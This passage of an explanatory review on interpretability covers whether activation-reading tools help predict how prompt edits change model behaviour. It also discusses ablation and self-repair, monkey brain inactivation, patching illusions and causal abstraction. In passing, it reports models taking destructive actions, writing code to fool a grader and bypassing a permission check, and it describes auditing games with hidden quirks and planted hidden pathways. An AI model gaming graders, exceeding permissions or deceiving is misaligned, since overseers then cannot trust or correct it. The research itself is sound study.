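To try to overturn this result, they gave Opus 2, 5 or 10 requests per claim and let it read 16, 32 or 64 positions per request. The score moved by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. For short transcripts, they gave Opus the natural language autoencoder's description of every token. They also had Claude Fable 5 rewrite the instructions and settings for each tool overnight. Neither change helped. The tools also did not improve predictions about another model, Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning, or about Gemma on the unfiltered set of 4,433 claims.

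Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some effects may be unpredictable until someone runs the experiment. But the transcript-only predictor made many mistakes, and the tools corrected too few of them to raise its score.

### Why the readings did not help

The readings did influence the predictions. In one case, Gemma explained a fragment of code as a trick to "prevent compiler optimization", but it was an artefact of the program that had produced the code. The predictor first guessed that the surrounding text had prompted this explanation. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly included the phrase about optimisation and never mentioned the surrounding text. The predictor then concluded, correctly, that Gemma had memorised the association and would give the same explanation if shown the fragment alone.

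In another case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions at that point were about generating examples of famous streamers. Since xqc is a famous streamer, the predictor wrongly decided that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

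Karvonen and colleagues looked for a general reason in the natural language autoencoder's output. Its descriptions almost always covered both the part of the prompt that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but they hardly ever connected the two. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the predictor saw a description of one causing the other in only 3 cases (0.6%). Reading every token of the transcripts would have raised this to 1.2%.

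A judge found at least one weaker hint in 47% of the claims where the edit mattered and 30% of those where it didn't. So the hints contained some information, but nearly all of it was already in the transcript. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the score by 0.001.

The predictor also seems to have treated the lack of a stated link as evidence that there was none. With the natural language autoencoder, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

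The link may be missing because activations don't contain it, in which case researchers would have to examine the weights or circuits. Activations may also contain it, but current tools may fail to express it or the predictors may not have used the tools well enough. The first explanation is quite plausible because "Gemma would get this right if the inputs had other names" is a fact about a different prompt, and Gemma doesn't need to represent that fact to make the mistake.

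This also helps explain why the same kinds of tools did well in earlier tests called auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret word it must not say, and an investigator has to uncover it. The secret word stands out because it shows up in the readings but nowhere in the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause is usually visible in the prompt, and the difficulty is telling which of many visible things matters.

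### What the transcript already shows

A predictor given only the transcript did just as well as one that also had readings from a natural language autoencoder. Without the transcript-only condition, the tools would have looked impressive, because the predictor with the readings scored 0.808, far better than chance, and often seemed to use them sensibly.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar check on the idea that activation readers are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses. They took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested a cause, including the planned rhyme about the rabbit. They described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked each model for five possible causes. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses at least 6 times out of 10.

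For the rhyme, though, the reading that the model is planning "rabbit" at a particular line break is more specific than a guess that it plans ahead. The experimenters used that detail to decide what to edit and where. A reading can therefore help design an experiment even when its general idea is easy to guess.

A transcript can also mislead, including the model's own reasoning. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When CHIVE moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, so the show's position had mattered much more than its fame.

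Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models became about as good at this as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. But after training on data about each other, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The results showed no sign that either model had useful private access to its own workings.

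### From CHIVE to system cards

Anthropic often uses these tools in its system cards, for example to interpret the destructive actions of Claude Mythos Preview. In a summary with the same title on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why their result may not carry over.

CHIVE covers behaviour that anyone with access to the model can explain by running an edit, whereas investigators writing system cards usually turn to activations when no such check is available. Most of CHIVE's cases are also simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. Writing code to fool a grader is more sophisticated, and the model may represent it more distinctly. Investigators can also concentrate on unusually specific or surprising readings, which may contain more information than the average reading in CHIVE, though choosing readings this way also selects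 the most striking errors.

System cards also tend to make claims about what a model believed or noticed, rather than about what would have changed its behaviour. Detecting that a model represents concealment can be useful in itself, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that such claims often imply a causal claim. For example, saying that a model thought it was legitimate to bypass a permission check is reassuring only if the model would otherwise not have bypassed it. A reading taken after a deceptive act can also mislead, because it may reflect the memory of the deception rather than the intention to deceive.

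They conclude that the tools can still be valuable, but that people should treat causal claims based on their output as only suggestive. Ideally, investigators would test such claims by changing the prompt or the activations, although designing an edit that isolates one cause is often hard. They also recommend separating what the transcript shows from what only the tools revealed, which most case studies in system cards don't do. In its assessment of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic partly did this by counting signs of a real environment that appeared in the readings but not in the surrounding text.

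A fuller comparison would take little effort. Two analysts could receive the same transcript, with only one also receiving the activation readings, and both could predict the results of several edits before anyone ran them. If the analyst with the readings did no better over many cases, the readings would have added nothing to the causal explanation, however well they seemed to fit it.

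## What an intervention leaves undecided

The results of edits can be hard to interpret too. A part can matter even if nothing changes when researchers remove it, as a dispute about the monkey brain illustrates.

### Silencing an area that predicts the choice

In these experiments, a monkey watches a moving pattern, judges its overall direction, and reports it by looking at one of two targets. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to visual motion. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) gradually raise or lower their firing as evidence for one target builds up, which made LIP a leading candidate for where the brain reaches such decisions.

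In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Katz, Yates and colleagues recorded from both areas and then silenced each with a drug. They measured how well a neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice when the motion favored neither option. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

| Area | How well neurons predicted the choice | Loss of sensitivity to motion after silencing |
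|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | 68.5% |
| LIP | 0.70 | 3.7% (not statistically significant) |

LIP looked like unit c in the invented example, which held a good copy of the decision that nothing else depended on. The drug had clearly worked, because when the same monkeys did a task where they could look at either target, they chose the one on the affected side less often. (Each half of the brain mainly handles the opposite side of the view.) Katz and colleagues also looked for signs that other areas were compensating, but performance didn't dip and then recover within or across sessions. Placing both targets on the affected side, so that the other half of the brain could help less, also made no clear difference.

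Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue and analysed the first 100 trials separately. All four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often. In most sessions this bias faded gradually and was nearly gone after 500 trials, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received the same drug as in the 2016 study, the bias also weakened from one session to the next.

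Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections missed many of the relevant neurons, so neighbouring neurons could quickly take over. They add that the motion in the 2016 study may have been so conspicuous that the monkeys did not need to gather evidence over time. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them by repeating the 2016 task with larger injections.

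The later result also doesn't show that LIP weighs the evidence. The monkeys became biased towards one side, while the effects on their sensitivity were inconsistent. A monkey that simply neglected one side would behave in much the same way. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that we should expect a bias, because the LIP in the other half of the brain still represents the evidence for both options. So silencing LIP can affect these decisions, but LIP's role in them remains open.

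Nobody knows which areas compensate when LIP is silenced. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes scans of monkeys' brains taken after this silencing. When the monkeys still chose a target on the affected side, several areas in both halves of the brain were more active than usual. The extra activity is consistent with compensation, but this evidence is only correlational.

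### Self-repair in language models

A language model can compensate for an ablation without any change to its weights. Its later parts receive different inputs and may produce different outputs that make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual attention heads. Each head adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, from which the model finally computes a score for every possible next token. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct token. The researchers replaced a head's output with what it had produced on unrelated text, then calculated:

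self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the replacement removes all of it, but the score falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so other changes in the network have made up for more than half of the loss.

Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the missing head, so the model predicted the token better without that head.

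Part of the effect comes from a simple rescaling step. Before the model computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's size. If a head's output points the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. When nothing else changes:

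change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · original score + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

If the original score is 15 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the change for the same head is 0.02 · 15 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

Another part of the self-repair comes from some later heads that lower the score of a name that earlier heads are already promoting. In the naming task, three heads in GPT-2 small copy the correct name to the output. If experimenters ablate those three, the later heads have less promotion to counteract, so they lower the score less. *Copy Suppression (2023)* attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to two such later heads. Neither these two heads nor the rescaling step needs to detect any damage, so "repair" is a slightly misleading name.

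An ablation with no effect therefore refutes the claim that the network needs the part under the conditions tested. It doesn't refute the claim that the part contributed to the behaviour before anyone removed it. Several further tests can make a null result more informative:

- Hold the later parts at their values from the original run, so that they can't compensate.
- Ablate the suspected backups together with the part.
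- Measure behaviour immediately after the edit, as Jeurissen and colleagues did with the first 100 trials.
- Use the same method on a part that is known to matter, as Katz and colleagues did with MT.

If none of these tests finds an effect, that is strong evidence that the part doesn't help cause the action. Disturbing heads one at a time, as in the web-agent study, provides much weaker evidence.

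### Edits that produce unnatural states

Holding later parts fixed combines values from two runs, which may put the network in a state that no real input would produce. Steering or patching a network can do the same. If the behaviour then changes as predicted, it may have changed in a way that never occurs in ordinary use.

Patching can combine ordinary activations into a state that ordinary inputs never produce. Suppose that ordinary inputs always give a pair of values within a circle of radius 1. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that patching single values will eventually produce such states for almost any shape.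 They also found that three common methods shift real networks away from their ordinary activations: adding the average difference between two groups of inputs, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping trained directions.

Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, but it can mislead if it activates a pathway that is normally idle. Grant and colleagues worked through an example by hand in a small network. They added the average difference between classes A and B to inputs from class B, and the network classified them as A. But for one of the two B inputs, that decision came entirely from a unit that is never active on real A inputs.

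How much this matters depends on the claim. An edit that works is enough to control a model, but it explains why the model acted as it did only if it works through the same mechanism the model uses without the edit.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a patch can give exactly the right answer through an idle pathway. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is:

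output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

Unit h₃ carries the number to the output. Unit h₁ also varies with x, but it has no connection to the output. Unit h₂ could affect the output, but it is always 0.

If we now run the network on 1 and patch in h₃ from a run on 5, the output changes to 5, as it should. Patching only the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally also changes the output to 5. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so the patch adds 4 to the sum by adding 2 to each unit.

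| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with h₃ patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the combined direction patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, h₃ is still 1, and the whole change comes from h₂, which is never active in ordinary runs. The patch used the variation in h₁ to activate h₂. The state in the third row also never occurs in ordinary runs, where h₁ and h₃ are always equal, but this is harmless because no later computation uses h₁.

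Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, again on the naming task. They used distributed alignment search to train a direction in a feed-forward layer that earlier researchers had found to contribute little. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the model's preference for the correct name. Patching just the trained direction reduced that preference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction was only 13.5%.

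A direction they trained in the residual stream kept much more of its effect after the same removal. It reduced the preference by 140.7% before the removal, enough that the model on average preferred the wrong name, and by 127.5% afterward.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such results illusions. They applied the removal test to h₃ in the copying network, where h₃ is clearly the correct explanation. After they removed the part that the output weights ignore, the patch changed the output to only 1.8 instead of 5, so a correct explanation also fails the test.

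The figure of 1.8 depends on the direction's length, because removing part of a direction shortens it and Wu and colleagues didn't rescale it. If we restore it to full length, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5, but the misleading direction then gives 5 as well. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is better than the correct direction's 1.8. The test can't identify the misleading direction in this network either way, so the objection holds for the toy example. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer writes to 768 dimensions rather than to a single output.

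Wu and colleagues also note that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a direction that removes about half of the preference can matter even if it rarely changes the answer alone. That seems right, so a low success rate isn't enough reason to ignore the direction.

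### Detecting the wrong route

One safeguard is to measure how far an edited activation lies from ordinary ones. *reward-lens (2026)*, a software library for studying models that score responses, flags distant activations and treats them as harmful if the patch also has a sizeable effect.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance is a good guide. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose "is" or "are" to match a noun, or "he" or "she" to match a person. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved normally until an edit activated a pathway. The researchers then switched the pathways off again to identify exactly which successful edits had depended on them.

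They also developed a different test of what happens after the edit. It keeps every later neuron it examines within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. A stricter version first moves each later layer's activations towards similar ordinary ones. The table gives the AUC for separating successes that depended on a planted pathway from genuine ones, where 0.5 is chance.

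| Test | Pathway pushes single neurons out of range | Only the combination of neurons is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest ordinary activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Keeping later neurons in range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Stricter version | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

An edit's distance from ordinary activations was often worse than guessing at showing whether the edit was genuine, because misleading edits tended to lie closer to those activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often requires a larger change. The *reward-lens* measure uses a different kind of distance and gave inconsistent results, with scores from 0.28 to 0.82.

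The new test works well on pathways that push single neurons out of range, but it was designed to detect those. The last column shows the more realistic challenge, where the results depend heavily on the model and the task.

Methods that train an edit to succeed are especially likely to find such pathways. In the pronoun task, when a pathway was of the easily detected kind, distributed alignment search relied on it for 81% to 100% of its successes. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty for unusual activity in later layers. This cut the share of successes that relied on such pathways from almost all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred the search from the directions that carry the information, it found some false successes despite the penalty.

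Planted pathways can't show how often natural ones mislead researchers. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended on out-of-range activity. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on the "is" or "are" task looked suspicious when the researchers barred the search from the most obvious directions. The low figures are only partly reassuring, because in the models with planted pathways the same check caught at most 2.6% of the cases where only the combination was unusual.

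Grant and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by training the swap to produce activations close to the average of real ones with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the shift without making the swaps less successful. They caution that a smaller shift doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and Liu and Chen's results on distance make that a serious concern. Penalising unusual activity in later layers addresses the problem more directly, but Liu and Chen have so far tried this only on GPT-2.

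Evidence that doesn't come from interventions can also help. In the Sokoban network, researchers found the weights that build the plan in ordinary play, so their account of the plan doesn't rest on edits alone.

### Testing for a named algorithm

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might add a and b first and then c, or it might start with b and c. Both algorithms always give the same total, so running the network on ordinary inputs can't show which one it uses.

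*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain interchange interventions. The experimenter chooses a place in the network that might store an intermediate result, such as a + b. The experimenter then runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces the activations at that place with those from a second input, the source. The experimenter makes the same swap for the corresponding variable in the proposed algorithm and checks whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

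Take the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7):

| What the place stores | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 1 + (5 + 7) = 13 |
| a + c | (4 + 7) + 2 = 13 |
| The total | 4 + 5 + 7 = 16 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

If the network answers 12, the result fits a + b and counts against the others. This depends on the choice of source. With (4, 5, 6), which Geiger and colleagues use in their illustration, the predicted answer is 12 whether a + b or b + c is swapped, so that result would not distinguish between them.

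One swap could match by luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs. *Arithmetic in the Wild (2026)* defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of pairs for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. This score needs a baseline, because a lucky match is much more likely with two possible answers than with thirty.

Even a perfect score doesn't prove that the network has computed the variable at that place. An early layer might only store a, b and c as three separate numbers. An experimenter can change a and b there so that their sum becomes 9 and their difference stays the same. The stored numbers are then 4, 5 and 3. The network answers 12, as it would if the layer stored a + b, even though the layer hasn't added anything.

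The experimenter could check for this by swapping *a* alone. If the answer becomes 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, the layer still holds *a* separately from *b*.

### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations can pass such tests. They trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true but not both. Another is to check whether only the first is true or only the second is.

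The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 consistent ways of assigning logical operations to its neurons. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could represent each variable. Both algorithms had matches with perfect interchange accuracy, 159 in total.

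Widening the network's hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms.

This problem may be less severe in practice than it is for XOR. XOR has two true-or-false inputs, which give only four cases. A true-or-false variable can respond to those cases in only 16 ways, so many different variables will coincide. In a richer task, rival explanations have more chances to differ. Consistent with this, Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logical functions at once, though the number no longer clearly fell beyond four functions.

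The problem remained with a more complex task. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Many of these probably differ by only a connection or two, so they may not be thousands of different explanations of how the network works. Still, finding one circuit that reproduces the behaviour is weak evidence that it is the only one.

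Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve this, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a quite different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, or to pass several kinds of test. They also consider the reply that explanations don't have to be unique as long as they predict behaviour and help people control it. This is reasonable for many engineering purposes, but less satisfactory when two explanations agree on every input tested and would disagree on an important untested one.

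### How flexible the mapping may be

The number of possible explanations also depends on how researchers map activations to an algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma (2025)* showed that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough nonlinear mapping can match any network to any algorithm.

The adding network shows how this can happen. Suppose that its activations distinguish every input but store the numbers in a scrambled form. A flexible mapping can learn to decode a, b and c from the activations, add a and b itself, replace the sum with 9, and write back the activations for (4, 5, 3). The network then answers 12, whatever order it adds in. The experimenter concludes that the network computes a + b as a step, but the mapping did that addition. Checks for unnatural states would not catch this, because a real input produces the same activations.

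The usual remedy is to restrict the mapping. Grant and colleagues, for example, considered only linear mappings, which can rotate and stretch the activations but can't carry out arbitrary calculations. This makes an empty success much harder to achieve but still possible, as the example of the layer that stores three separate numbers shows. A linear search may also miss a variable that the network stores in a nonlinear form.

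Testing on new inputs gives some further protection, because a mapping that has only memorised how to get the right answers for its training pairs should fail on others. In an earlier study of how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning problem, Wu and colleagues report about 85% interchange accuracy in demanding tests of this kind. Grant and colleagues trained a mapping on one group of classes from an artificial ten-class task and tested it on the rest. Mappings that produced less natural activations in training tended to do worse on the new classes.

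A mapping that has learned to add will also add new numbers correctly, so success on new inputs can't show whether the mapping or the network did the adding. A useful control would be to train an equally flexible mapping on a network with random weights. If that mapping also scored well, the original score would be weak evidence of what the trained network had learned.

Researchers can also choose swaps for which the rival algorithms predict different answers, and report which algorithms remain possible. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available experiments can't distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. A researcher who made only the swap from (4, 5, 7) and got 13 would have to report both b + c and a + c as possibilities. A further swap from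 (4, 6, 8) would separate them, because b + c predicts 15 and a + c predicts 14.
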